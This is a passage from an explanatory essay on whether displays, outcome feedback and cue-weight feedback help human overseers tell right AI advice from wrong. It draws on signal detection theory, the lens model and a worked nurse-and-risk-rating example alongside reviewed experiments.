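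With display A, H is 0.9 and F is 0.8, so d′ is 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44, slightly below the 0.52 with no display. Her c falls from −0.26 to −1.06. Display A has made her more willing to accept advice but no better at judging it. With display B, d′ is 1.37 and c is −0.16, so nearly all of the change is in how well she judges advice.

If the overseer with display B accepted the AI system's judgements as readily as she does with display A, while keeping her better discrimination, she would be right on about 84 cases and would finally be more accurate than the AI system. But she would catch only 7 errors instead of 14. The threshold that gives the highest accuracy differs from the one that catches the most errors, so a hospital has to choose between them according to how much harm each kind of mistake does.

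The theory also fits the lens model. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong with the system's behaviour, and lists ways a poor interface can keep people from noticing them. In the lens model, the hidden fact is now whether the advice is wrong. A display improves discrimination only if it contains a cue to that fact and the overseer can use it. Anything that only makes the system look competent shifts the threshold instead.

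*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI systems were right 77 per cent of the time. When people's first answers differed from the advice, they switched to right advice in only 34 per cent of cases and resisted wrong advice in 80 per cent. By the formulas above, those rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, which means that people were only weakly able to tell right advice from wrong and tended to keep their own answers. Their c is positive partly because the calculation leaves out every case in which they already agreed with the system, so it can't be compared with the values for displays A and B. In 16 further conditions where the AI system explained its answer, the researchers found no clear overall change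 in either measure.

They also tested an alternative in which a person and the AI system answer separately and a second person, who has not seen the system's answer, breaks any tie. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the system's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. But it was about 12 points less accurate on cases where the system was wrong, so it let more of the system's errors through. The second person sided with the system in 71 per cent of ties where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47 per cent of ties where it was wrong.

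The meaning of a change in threshold depends on what the study counts as the signal. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme, with or without help from an AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between displays. People who saw a recommendation had a lower threshold than those working alone, and adding an explanation lowered it most. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same threshold as those with no help. The signal in this study was the theme, so a lower threshold means that people were readier to say a theme was present. This is different from being readier to accept the AI system's advice, because half the time the system might have advised that there was no theme.

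### How the AI system's accuracy shapes the result

In the invented test, the AI system was right on 80 cases. If the overseer accepted and rejected right and wrong advice at the same rates with a better or worse system, the ranking of the displays would change:

| AI system's accuracy | No display | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 55% | 75% |
| 80% | 66% | 76% | 78% |
| 95% | 69% | 86.5% | 79.5% |

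When the AI system is right half the time, extra deference gains nothing and display A does harm. Display A does much better than the alternative when the system is right 95 per cent of the time, even though it leaves four fifths of the errors uncorrected. If a study reports only team accuracy, its result therefore depends partly on how good an AI system its designers chose.

Designers could fill the test with errors, but people would probably notice and behave differently. Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier findings that people over-rely on highly accurate automation and under-rely on unreliable automation. A nurse who has just seen the system fail on every second patient will treat its next answer differently than she would on a ward where it usually works.

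A realistic test has the opposite problem, because it contains few errors to catch. Suppose each participant judges 30 cases with a system that is right 80 per cent of the time, so that 24 pieces of advice are right and 6 are wrong. If every answer were statistically independent, an experiment would need about 52 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the acceptance of right advice from 70 to 75 per cent. It would need about 260 per group for the same chance of detecting a rise in error-catching from 50 to 55 per cent. So an experiment may easily show that a display increased agreement but find no significant effect on error-catching only because it had too few participants. Recruiting more people doesn't fully solve this if they all see the same six errors, which may be unusually easy or hard to spot.

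### The 2024 meta-analysis and later reviews

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as an overseer does. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

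The result depended most on whether people or the AI system performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the system alone when the system was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI system was right 73 per cent of the time. On photographs of birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the system's help. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with help, so they would have done better to accept all the system's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement. If so, oversight will tend to fail where AI systems most outperform the people checking them.

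The meta-analysis measured performance without separating the four groups of decisions, so it can't show whether explanations help people catch errors. It would count both Display A and Display B as losses, since each leaves the overseer below the AI system's 80. An average effect near zero could also combine explanations that improve discrimination with others that only increase deference. The experiments used from 15 to 500 distinct cases, and the weighting did not account for that difference.

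Reviews from 2025 and 2026 show that the measures are still far from ordinary oversight. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's sample, 13 measured overreliance but only eight measured underreliance, and 20 used lay people. Nearly all the measures classify advice as either right or wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025) that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. A nurse who accepts a sound recommendation along with a false reason for it doesn't fit clearly into any of the four groups.

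*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study gave people one session, no practice, a median of 30 cases and no information about which answers had been right, which left them little chance to learn where an AI system goes wrong. In experiments with explanations, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when people never learned the outcomes (g = −0.31). The estimate was positive when people did learn the outcomes (g = 0.30), but it is based on only 24 effects and its uncertainty range includes zero. None of the studies directly compared people who learned the outcomes with people who did not, so other differences between the experiments could explain the gap.

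## Feedback about outcomes

Suppose the patient whom the nurse rated 7 and the AI system rated 3 goes to intensive care the next morning. The nurse's rating was closer this time, perhaps because her weights are better, or perhaps because of something neither she nor the system could have known, such as a blood clot that formed overnight. People need many outcomes, not just one, to tell whether her weights are better.

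### How chance interferes with learning

In the invented example, the true weights gave 1.15 for a patient with very fast breathing and a slightly raised heart rate. The nurse's weights gave 1.35, so she slightly overrates such patients. If she later learned each patient's exact severity score, and predictability was 0.90, the scores of identical patients would vary around 1.15 with a standard deviation of 0.3. About a quarter would be above 1.35, and each of those would suggest to her that she had rated the patient too low.

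A real outcome usually carries less information than a severity score, because it shows only whether the patient deteriorated. If a nurse put the risk at 30 per cent for a type of patient whose true risk was 20 per cent, she would need to see the outcomes of about 150 such patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

Anyone who adjusts her weights after every outcome is therefore partly adjusting them to chance. Take a nurse who already has the true weights and would otherwise apply them perfectly. After each patient, she multiplies her error by the value of each cue and changes that cue's weight by a fixed fraction of the result. This is a sensible rule, and if her weights were wrong it would on average move them towards the true ones. But it also makes her weights vary from patient to patient, which lowers her consistency:

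| Fraction of the error corrected | Patients needed to halve an error in a weight | Consistency if predictability is 0.90 | Consistency if predictability is 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 3 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| One tenth | 7 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| One fiftieth | 34 | Over 0.99 | 0.99 |

A nurse who reacts strongly to each error learns fast, but her judgements never settle. If she started with nothing left to learn on a task of average predictability (0.79), correcting a fifth of each error would reduce her accuracy from 0.79 to 0.68.

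People seem to look for patterns in chance events. Holzworth lists an experiment by Peterson and Ulehla in which 21 people predicted random events they produced themselves by throwing a die, so they had little reason to expect a pattern. They kept to the most likely answer more often than 21 others who saw a sequence prepared in advance. Sieck and Arkes (2005) write in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* that people also tend to switch hypotheses after a wrong answer, and that when the cues are imperfect they can't tell whether they have just abandoned the best strategy available.

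### Experiments on outcomes and accuracy

The best-known evidence that feedback about outcomes can do harm is a 1973 experiment by Hammond, Summers and Deane, which Holzworth summarises. Thirty students learned to make predictions from imperfect cues. Some saw the right answer after every trial, some received information about the properties of the task, and some received both. The students didn't need the right answers to improve, and seeing them impeded performance. Noise in the outcomes could explain this, because a student who already knows the real weights can learn nothing more about them from outcomes but can still react to chance. But with only 30 students in three groups, the experiment can't show how large or general the harm is.

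People can learn weights from outcomes when the task is simple enough. In a 1965 experiment by Peterson, Hammond and Summers, 57 people made 200 predictions from three cues. Their accuracy was about 0.73, compared with 0.83 for the best possible use of the cues. The ideal weights were 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Theirs were about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21, which were in the right order but slightly too even. The differences between their weights were clear after the first 40 trials.

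Karelaia and Hogarth compared kinds of feedback across the learning experiments in their meta-analysis. Their working paper, which covers 259 task environments, gives the results by type of feedback; the later published version (2008) covers 249. Over an average of about 100 trials, accuracy rose by 0.15 in environments with outcome feedback, 0.29 with task information and 0.26 with no feedback.

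These averages make outcome feedback look worse than it probably is. People who received it started with an accuracy of 0.44, compared with 0.33 for those with no feedback, so they had less room to improve. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that outcome feedback improved performance after they controlled for starting level and features of the task, and they attributed the differences in the averages to those factors. Task information did help people match the real weights and apply them consistently, much as Todd and Hammond had found in 1965. But only ten environments had no feedback, compared with about a hundred that had outcome feedback, and the experimenters had not assigned feedback at random across tasks. The meta-analysis is stronger evidence that outcome feedback adds little than that it does harm.

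The case against outcome feedback is also weaker when people put things into categories, as an overseer does when accepting or rejecting advice. *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* reports that in earlier research, at least some kinds of additional feedback usually improved on outcomes alone when the task involved quantities. When it involved categories, additional feedback failed to help or made performance worse. In the paper's own three experiments, additional feedback did help with categories if it let people work out whether each cue counted for or against a category. A nurse already knows that fast breathing is a bad sign, so she may gain less from such feedback than someone learning an artificial task.

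The other judge's influence can also limit what a person learns from outcomes. In one of Brehmer's 1973 experiments, which Holzworth also summarises, 54 pairs of students learned a task together. They seemed to give too much weight to what their partners told them and too little to the feedback from the task. In another, with 48 pairs, students who had been using only the valid cue began to use a worthless one when their partner relied on it. So even a nurse who sees outcomes might adopt the AI system's mistake about blood pressure.

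### Learning how good an AI system is and where it fails

An overseer can use outcomes to learn how often the AI system is right overall or which kinds of case it gets wrong. The first takes far fewer outcomes. If a system is right on 80 per cent of patients, its accuracy on 50 patients will usually be within about six percentage points of that figure. Knowing its overall accuracy helps her decide how much to rely on the system in general, but not which advice to reject.

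Suppose the system's errors are concentrated among patients who breathe fast but have normal blood pressure. They make up a tenth of all patients, and the system is right about only half of them. In 50 patients, the nurse will see about five of this kind, and the system will be wrong about two or three of them. Even if it were no worse on these patients than on others, it would get two or more of the five wrong a quarter of the time. To have a good chance of recognising the weakness, she would need to see about 16 such patients, or 160 patients in all. She would also need to suspect this combination of cues, and three cues that can each be normal or worrying give eight combinations.

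In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal and colleagues call the line between the cases an AI system gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. In their experiments, people worked better with a system when few features defined this boundary and the system failed reliably on the cases those features pick out. A system that always fails on patients with pacemakers would be much easier to oversee than one that sometimes fails on patients with an unusual combination of five readings, even if both made the same number of errors.

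Sometimes people can catch errors without learning anything about the boundary. Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, had students classify mammograms or judge which way dots on a screen were moving, with help from an algorithm. They told the students that the algorithm was right 70 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was the same on easy and hard items, so an item's difficulty gave no clue to whether the algorithm was wrong. In the dot task, people alone were right on about 95 per cent of easy items and 52 per cent of hard ones. The students learned to ignore the algorithm on easy items and rely on it on hard ones.

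If half the items are easy, this strategy gives an accuracy of about 82 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for always accepting the advice and 73 per cent for always ignoring it. It catches nearly all of the algorithm's errors on easy items and none on hard ones. The students had learned where they were reliable from training and from summaries of their own performance. An overseer can use the same strategy only if she can recognise a part of the job that she does better than the AI system. It doesn't help her find the system's errors in cases where the system is usually better than she is, and those are the cases where she most needs another method.

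### Outcomes and explanations in the same experiment

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) compared outcome feedback directly with explanations in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*. They ran the same experiment twice, with 800 people from one online panel and 711 from another. Their 2021 preprint, *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, describes the experiments in detail.

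Participants predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. For each couple, they saw the man's and woman's ages and races, their ratings of each other on six qualities such as attractiveness and sincerity, and a score for how similar their interests were. They first gave a probability for each of 12 couples without help. Then they went through the couples again, saw the AI system's prediction for each and could revise their own. The first two couples were for practice.

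The groups differed in what else they saw during the second round. A third of the groups saw no explanation. Another third saw a bar chart of the factors that mattered most to the system in general, made with a method called SHAP, and the rest saw a chart of the factors behind each particular prediction, made with a method called LIME. Within each of these conditions, some participants learned whether the couple had gone on a second date, and others did not. Those who did learned it only after revising their prediction for that couple, so the outcome could influence only their later predictions.

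Outcome feedback increased the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts increased it by 0.09 to 0.15, and only one of the four estimates was statistically significant. Combining the charts with outcome feedback had no extra effect. Outcome feedback also reduced error by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment, but by only about 0.05 in the second, which could have been due to chance. The charts had no detectable effect on accuracy.

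The AI system was more accurate than the participants on average, so following it more would tend to reduce their error even if they caught none of its mistakes. The preprint's figures for participants who saw no chart suggest that they did not learn to follow it less when it was wrong:

| | Without outcomes | With outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Revised predictions that were more accurate | 57% | 57% |
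| Revised predictions that were less accurate | 21% | 23% |
| Average fall in error when more accurate | 31% | 43% |
| Average rise in error when less accurate | 62% | 72% |
| Overall change in error | −14.6% | −18.5% |

People who saw outcomes gained more when a revision helped and lost more when it hurt, but their revisions helped no more often. The pattern was much the same in the groups with charts, except that the share of harmful revisions fell by about two percentage points. Some harmful revisions may have moved away from a correct prediction rather than towards a wrong one, since the figures don't separate the two. Still, the simplest reading is that seeing outcomes made people move further towards the system, whether it was right or wrong.

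An exploratory analysis of the order of events supports this reading. When participants saw outcomes, their reliance on the system generally grew from one couple to the next. But when following the system had just made a prediction worse, they relied on it less for the next couple, and their error on that couple tended to rise. One failure is very little evidence that the system is wrong about a different couple, so this looks like another case of people reacting to chance. Ahn and colleagues show that people can quickly learn from outcomes that an AI system is generally good, but ten scored couples were far too few for participants to learn where it failed.

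### When outcomes do not change reliance

Other researchers found that feedback about outcomes didn't even increase reliance on a formula. In *Does Feedback Increase Decision Aid Use Among Hiring Professionals?*, Thiele, Jackson and colleagues (2020) asked 900 people with hiring experience to choose between two applicants in each of 20 pairs and to predict how well each applicant would perform. They had a formula that combined scores for conscientiousness, cognitive ability and an unstructured interview. After each decision, some learned how far off their own predictions were, some learned this about the formula's predictions, and some learned both. The researchers expected seeing both to be the most persuasive, but neither kind of feedback significantly changed how closely people's choices or predictions matched the formula's.

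Feedback can make people less likely to follow a useful rule. Liang and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment by Arkes and others in which students used three grades to decide whether other students had qualified for honours. The experimenters gave them a rule that was right 70 per cent of the time, and warned some of them that people who tried to beat it usually did worse. Most still departed from the rule, and did so more often when they received feedback.

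Sieck and Arkes studied how much feedback it would take to change people's minds. Participants predicted whether potential jurors supported assisted suicide for the terminally ill, using five facts about each juror, such as age and religious attendance. They could click a button to see the prediction of a statistical equation, which was right on 74 per cent of new cases. In the first experiment, some of the 114 students saw the right answer after each of 120 practice cases. On the 60 test cases, these students looked at the equation's prediction 30 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for the other students. This difference could have been due to chance. Seeing the answers did not improve accuracy or reduce overconfidence.

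All 148 participants in the second experiment saw outcomes. Some also saw graphs comparing their confidence with their accuracy, which had no clear effect. Every 40 cases, others had to consider whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation. This group looked at the equation more often in the test but did not become significantly more accurate.

In the third experiment, Sieck and Arkes made the graphs harder to ignore by having participants answer questions from memory about their accuracy, their confidence and how far they should adjust that confidence. Participants then looked at the equation on 68 per cent of test cases, compared with 48 per cent for the control group, and their accuracy rose from 64 to 68 per cent. A designer who wants people to use a decision aid would usually welcome this result.

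For an overseer, the result is less encouraging. The intensified feedback made participants agree with the equation more often, on 87 per cent of cases compared with 78 per cent in the control group. If the equation was right on 74 per cent of the test cases, these averages imply that participants avoided about 13 per cent of its errors with the feedback and about 23 per cent without it. In each group, they departed from the equation about as often when it was right as when it was wrong, so they had almost no ability to tell when its advice was right.

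After the intensified feedback, participants also still overestimated how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. They put it at 54 per cent of these cases, when the true figure was about 20 per cent. But better self-knowledge might not have helped them catch the equation's errors. The equation already combined the same five facts by a statistical method, so those facts probably contained few clues to where it was wrong. An overseer in this position needs a cue that the system lacks, such as a patient looking grey at the bedside.

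Ahn and colleagues showed participants the AI system's prediction every time, while Sieck and Arkes's participants had to ask for the equation's prediction. This may explain why Ahn and colleagues found an increase in reliance and the other experiments mostly did not, since people who seldom look at an aid learn little about it from outcomes. It can't explain the hiring result, however, because Thiele and colleagues told participants directly how accurate the formula had been.

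### Stated limits and experienced performance

Designers could instead tell overseers about a system's weaknesses before they use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 people in Britain, who judged an AI system that classified photographs of skin lesions as melanoma or harmless. Each of five groups received a different introduction to the system. One group saw no examples of its predictions, one saw confident predictions, one saw unconfident predictions, and another saw one of each. The fifth group also learned that small changes to a photograph, such as rotating or blurring it, could greatly change the prediction.

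Each participant then saw one of five sets of 15 cases, each with a different mixture of right and wrong predictions. Each case showed a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was likely to be and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction. Participants rated how much they trusted the prediction and how accurate they thought it was. The researchers defined calibration as the distance between these ratings and measures of the system's actual performance, such as its accuracy on that set.

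The set of cases people saw accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in the calibration of their trust ratings, and the introduction accounted for about a further 3 per cent. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people encounter matter more than what they learn beforehand, but this comparison exaggerates the difference. Someone who rated every prediction at 70, without noticing how the system performed, would be well calibrated on a set where it was right 70 per cent of the time and badly calibrated on a set where it did worse. The set of cases accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in the ratings themselves, and the introduction for about 5 per cent more.

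Calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants could not check the system's predictions against the right answers, which only the researchers knew. The study therefore gives no reason to think that exposure to an AI system without outcome feedback teaches people where it fails. It also measured ratings rather than decisions to accept or reject advice. The warning about small changes affected the ratings of individual predictions, but it described a general weakness and gave participants no way to recognise a wrong prediction.

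### Late, costly and unknown outcomes

In most experiments, participants see the right answer moments after making a judgement. Few overseers learn it that quickly. Ahn and colleagues point out that it may take decades to learn whether someone develops a disease as predicted. Outcomes come sooner on a hospital ward, but serious ones are rare. At the rate Romero-Brufau and colleagues recorded, a nurse with four patients per shift would see a serious outcome about once every 46 shifts, and the AI system might have been right about most of those patients.

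A decision can hide or change the outcome that would show whether it was right. An employer who follows an AI system's advice to reject an applicant never learns how well that person would have done, so the employer can discover wrong appointments but not wrong rejections. A nurse may ignore the system's low rating of 3, watch the patient closely and call a doctor in time to prevent an emergency. The records will show an uneventful night, and the system's rating will look correct. If she learns from such outcomes, she will come to defer to the system on the patients for whom her own judgement made a difference.

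Outcomes can also be wrong. A patient may go to intensive care because a bed was free, or stay on the ward because none was. In another 1973 experiment that Holzworth summarises, Connolly and Miklausich gave people outcome feedback that contained varying amounts of error. People performed worse as the error increased, mainly because they applied what they knew less consistently. Bonaiuto found in the same year that ambiguous outcomes seemed to stop people from changing their judgements at all.

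A hospital can avoid some of these problems by collecting old cases whose outcomes are known. Staff could have specialists check the doubtful ones, then choose many examples of the kinds of patient on which the AI system does badly. A nurse could then see 16 patients with fast breathing and normal blood pressure in an afternoon, instead of waiting for them to turn up among 160. But someone has to find the system's weak spots before choosing the examples, and by then it may be simpler to tell the nurse what they are. Old cases also don't help with new kinds of error, or with questions to which nobody can establish the right answer. For these, the overseer has to judge the advice from the evidence and from how the AI system used it.

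## Feedback about cue weights

A nurse who studies old cases still has to work out which cues matter, and this is slow because patients' outcomes depend partly on chance. A statistician can calculate the cues' weights and show them to her. She could then learn that breathing rate deserves more weight than blood pressure without waiting for dozens of patients to deteriorate.

### How researchers calculate and display weights

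Policy capturing, also called judgement analysis, estimates how much weight a person gives each cue. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) illustrates it with Dhami and Ayton's study of bail decisions. To find out which cues might matter, Dhami and Ayton read legal guidelines, interviewed judges and watched hearings. They settled on nine, including the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's ties to the community, and sent 81 British judges the same 41 invented cases. Seven cases were repeats, which showed how consistently each judge decided. Dhami and Ayton kept another seven aside to test whether a model of a judge's other decisions could predict the judge's decisions on those seven.

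On a ward, the procedure would have these steps:

1. Collect the nurse's ratings of a set of patients, along with each patient's breathing rate, heart rate and blood pressure.
2. Fit a regression that predicts her ratings from the three cues. This gives her weights.
3. Fit another that predicts the AI system's ratings of the same patients.
4. Fit another that predicts what actually happened to patients. This gives the true weights.
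5. Put all the weights on the same scale and display them side by side.

With the invented weights from earlier, rescaled so that each row adds up to 100 per cent, the display would look like this:

| | Breathing rate | Heart rate | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| AI system | 18% | 27% | 55% |
| True relation to deterioration | 50% | 30% | 20% |

The nurse needs the last row to know which weights are right. It also shows her that the system gives too little weight to breathing rate and too much to blood pressure. She can therefore predict that the system will underrate patients who breathe fast and have normal blood pressure, like the one she rated 7.

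People describe their own weights poorly, so the simpler method of asking the nurse for hers is unreliable. People are better at recognising their weights. Dhami and Mumpower report that Reilly and Doherty's participants were quite successful at picking out their own weights from several sets.

Calculated weights can also be wrong. On the original scale, the nurse's weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a consistency of 0.80, the estimate of each weight would typically be off by about 0.11 after 25 patients, and heart rate and blood pressure would come out in the wrong order about one time in ten. After 100 patients, the typical error would be about 0.05. Correlated cues make the estimates much worse. If every pair of cues had a correlation of 0.9, the typical error after 25 patients would be almost 0.3, as large as her weight for heart rate. An AI system is easier to study, since it can rate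 thousands of patients overnight.

The true weights are the hardest to obtain because they require data on outcomes. With one serious outcome per 184 patient-shifts, about seven in eight blocks of 25 patient-shifts would contain none, so a hospital would have to calculate the true weights from years of records.

### Showing people the true weights

Todd and Hammond first tested this kind of feedback in 1965. According to Holzworth, they gave 72 students cards that each showed a circle with a line across it and a pointer on its edge. The students estimated a number on the back of each card from three cues, which were the size of the circle and the positions of the line and the pointer. One group saw the number after each estimate, another received weight feedback, and a third received both.

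According to Dhami and Mumpower, one group of students received weight feedback after each of eight blocks of 25 cards. They learned the true weights, the weights they had used and how closely their estimates had followed the real numbers. They became more accurate than students who saw only the real numbers. Students who received both kinds of feedback did no better than those who received weight feedback alone.

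The true weights summarise the same kind of information that the other students received one card at a time. A student who could run a regression mentally could have worked them out from the numbers on the cards. The display gave students the result of that calculation, with much of the chance variation averaged out before they could react to it. So the experiment shows that people learn more from outcomes when someone else has analysed them first, not that they can do without outcomes.

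The students with weight feedback also received several pieces of information at once, so any of them could have produced the improvement. Newton separated some of these in an experiment the same year, which Holzworth also summarises. People predicted students' average grades from four cues and never saw the real averages. Participants in five conditions learned their overall accuracy, and some also saw the true weights, their own weights or both, depending on the condition. Accuracy improved significantly in the three conditions that included the true weights. People could learn from their overall accuracy that something was wrong, but not which weight to change.

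Later experiments confirmed the importance of the true weights. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992) compared the three parts of cognitive feedback and found that people needed task information to improve. Balzer, Hammer and colleagues repeated the test with 323 students in *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance* (1994). Each student received task information alone, information about their own judgements alone, both, or both plus information about how well their judgements matched the task. Again, students' judgements improved only when they received task information.

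The 1994 experiment also varied how the feedback was presented. Half of the combinations used graphs instead of text and numbers, and half included a fuller version of the feedback. Neither change had much effect on performance or on students' reactions to the feedback. If the groups were about equal in size, each comparison had roughly 160 students per side, enough to detect a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. A better display could still have a smaller benefit, but the content of the feedback mattered more than its appearance.

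**When outcomes work nearly as well.** Newell and Shanks describe an exception in the Brunswik Society's *Newsletter 2002* (2002), a collection of short research reports by psychologists who use the lens model. In a task with four cues, people who received task information outperformed people who saw only outcomes. Newell and Shanks then put the cues and the answer on the same scale, as when someone predicts tomorrow's temperature from four people's forecasts of it. The people who saw only outcomes improved, and the difference largely disappeared. With a shared scale, people can directly see how far each forecast was from the outcome.

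This exception matters for oversight because an AI system's risk rating is on the same scale as the nurse's own judgement, while a breathing rate is not. She may therefore learn how much to rely on the system's rating about as well from outcomes as from a display of cue weights. Outcomes are a much poorer way than the display to learn how much a few extra breaths per minute should worry her.

**When people can't apply the weights.** In the newsletter, Chasseigne also describes an experiment with people aged 20 to 30, 65 to 75 and 76 to 90. They predicted a value from three cues, one of which worked in reverse, so that a higher reading meant a lower answer. The two older groups learned this relationship much less well than the young adults. When the experimenters gave people information about the task, those aged 65 to 75 could use it fairly well, but the oldest group could not. Hospital staff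 are younger, but they also use cues that work in reverse, such as blood oxygen, where a low reading is worrying. Even when a display shows the nurse the right weights, she still has to apply them to each patient.

### Using weights to settle conflicts

Hammond and Brehmer also used weight feedback to help people settle disagreements. In 1973 they described a computer program called POLICY, originally COGNOGRAPH. Dhami and Olsson explain that people could use it to express their own policies, compare them with each other's, and see how changing them would affect the conflict. Both sides could then examine a dispute over conclusions as a difference in weights.

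Balke, Hammond and Meyer tried this approach in their re-enactment of the Dow Chemical negotiations, where managers and union representatives had misjudged each other's policies. Both reviews of Hammond's work cite the study as evidence that weight feedback can reduce conflict faster. But the negotiators were judging how desirable possible settlements were, which has no correct answer apart from what the two sides want. If both sides preferred a contract to a strike, agreement was itself a success. Agreement between a nurse and an AI system about a patient's risk is not enough, because both can be wrong.

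A hospital version of POLICY could therefore mislead its users. Suppose the nurse used it to see how different weights would change her predicted conflict with the AI system. If she copied the system's weights, most of the conflict would disappear, but the program would show her the resulting loss of accuracy only if it also contained the patients' outcomes.

#### Consistency as a separate benefit

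Weight feedback may also help people use their weights more consistently. Sengupta and Te'eni (1993), in *Cognitive Feedback in GDSS*, studied group decision software with 30 three-person groups, half of which received feedback from the computer while they worked. At different stages, such feedback can show people the weights they have used, how far the members agree and how consistently the group makes its joint decisions.

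Brehmer had found that people become less consistent as they give up their old weights. In Sengupta and Te'eni's experiment, people who received feedback kept more control over their decisions as their strategies converged. The researchers give the example of rating job applicants from work experience, test scores and education, where no one can point to a correct rating. Their results therefore cover consistency and convergence, but don't show whether feedback makes groups more accurate.

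Where there is a right answer, greater consistency can improve accuracy even if the weights move in the wrong direction. In the nurse's example, feedback that raised her consistency from 0.80 to 0.98 could have these results:

| Nurse's weights after feedback | Consistency | Agreement with the AI system | Nurse's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own, before feedback | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Her own | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
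| Halfway to the AI system's | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| The AI system's | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.63 |

When the overseer moves halfway to the system's weights, agreement and accuracy both rise sharply, but the whole gain in accuracy comes from her becoming more consistent. She would have done slightly better had she become just as consistent and kept her own weights. To show that seeing an AI system's weights makes people more accurate, an experiment would need to compare people who see the weights with people who receive help only with consistency.

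Anderson and Stewart report in the Brunswik Society's newsletter that, in six experiments, some very simple and inexpensive changes made people more reliable and therefore more accurate. A hospital could try such changes without knowing the AI system's weights or the true ones, and the nurse's judgement would stay independent of the system's.

#### Learning what the other side wants

Learning about another person's priorities sometimes produces better results as well as more agreement. In *Social judgment, feedback, and interpersonal learning in negotiation* (Thompson and DeHarpport, 1994), pairs of people completed four bargaining tasks. After each task, some received a full account of their opponent's interests in it, others learned only the opponent's result, and the rest learned nothing about the opponent. People who received the full account judged their opponents' interests more accurately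 and reached better agreements in later tasks. Learning only the opponent's result did not help.

The agreements served both sides' interests more fully. For example, if a union cares most about wages and an employer cares most about the length of the contract, each can give way on the other's main concern. They can find this trade only if each knows what the other wants.

In such a negotiation, the other person's priorities are part of the task, so telling a negotiator about them is like telling a participant in Todd and Hammond's experiment the true weights. But the nurse's AI system has no interests that the final rating needs to satisfy, so knowing that its ratings depend on blood pressure is useful to her only if it helps her judge the patient or work out when the system is wrong. Thompson and DeHarpport's result is therefore good evidence for showing negotiators each other's priorities,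 but weak evidence that seeing an AI system's weights would help an overseer.

### Experiments with automated aids

Two research teams applied the lens model to people working with automated aids. Their experiments come closest to the nurse's situation, although they predate modern AI systems.

#### An aircraft-identification aid

Seong and Bisantz (2008), in *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust*, had people identify aircraft with the help of an automated aid. Their contribution to the Brunswik Society's newsletter describes the kind of arrangement they wanted to model, in which an operator sees raw sensor information while the aid combines the same information into a simple estimate, such as the probability of an attack. The operator then decides whether to accept the estimate.

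Seong and Bisantz varied the quality of the aid and gave some participants lens-model information about it. These participants judged better than those who had only the aid. Their trust also matched the aid's quality more closely, and they could compensate when the aid was poor. According to the newsletter, the information helped more as the aid got worse. This is encouraging for oversight, because people most need help when the system they are using is unreliable.

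But a description of an aid can cover both its policies, meaning how it uses the cues, and its performance, meaning how good its answers are. *Trust, Automation, and Feedback*, a chapter about this line of research (online edition 2012), proposes giving people information about both before they have to work with an automated judge. Knowing about its performance alone could produce much the same results.

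Suppose an operator's own judgements have a correlation of 0.70 with the truth and that the operator's errors are unrelated to the aid's. With no information about the aid, the operator treats it as if its accuracy were 0.90. With information, the operator combines the two judgements in the best possible way. The operator's final accuracy would be:

| Aid's actual accuracy | Operator assumes 0.90 | Operator knows the aid's accuracy |
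|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.72 |

As Seong and Bisantz found, the information helps more when the aid is worse, even though the operator here knows nothing about the aid's weights. The operator almost ignores the worst aid and so does about as well as when working alone. A real operator and aid would probably make related errors because they use the same sensors, but knowing which aids to distrust would still help.

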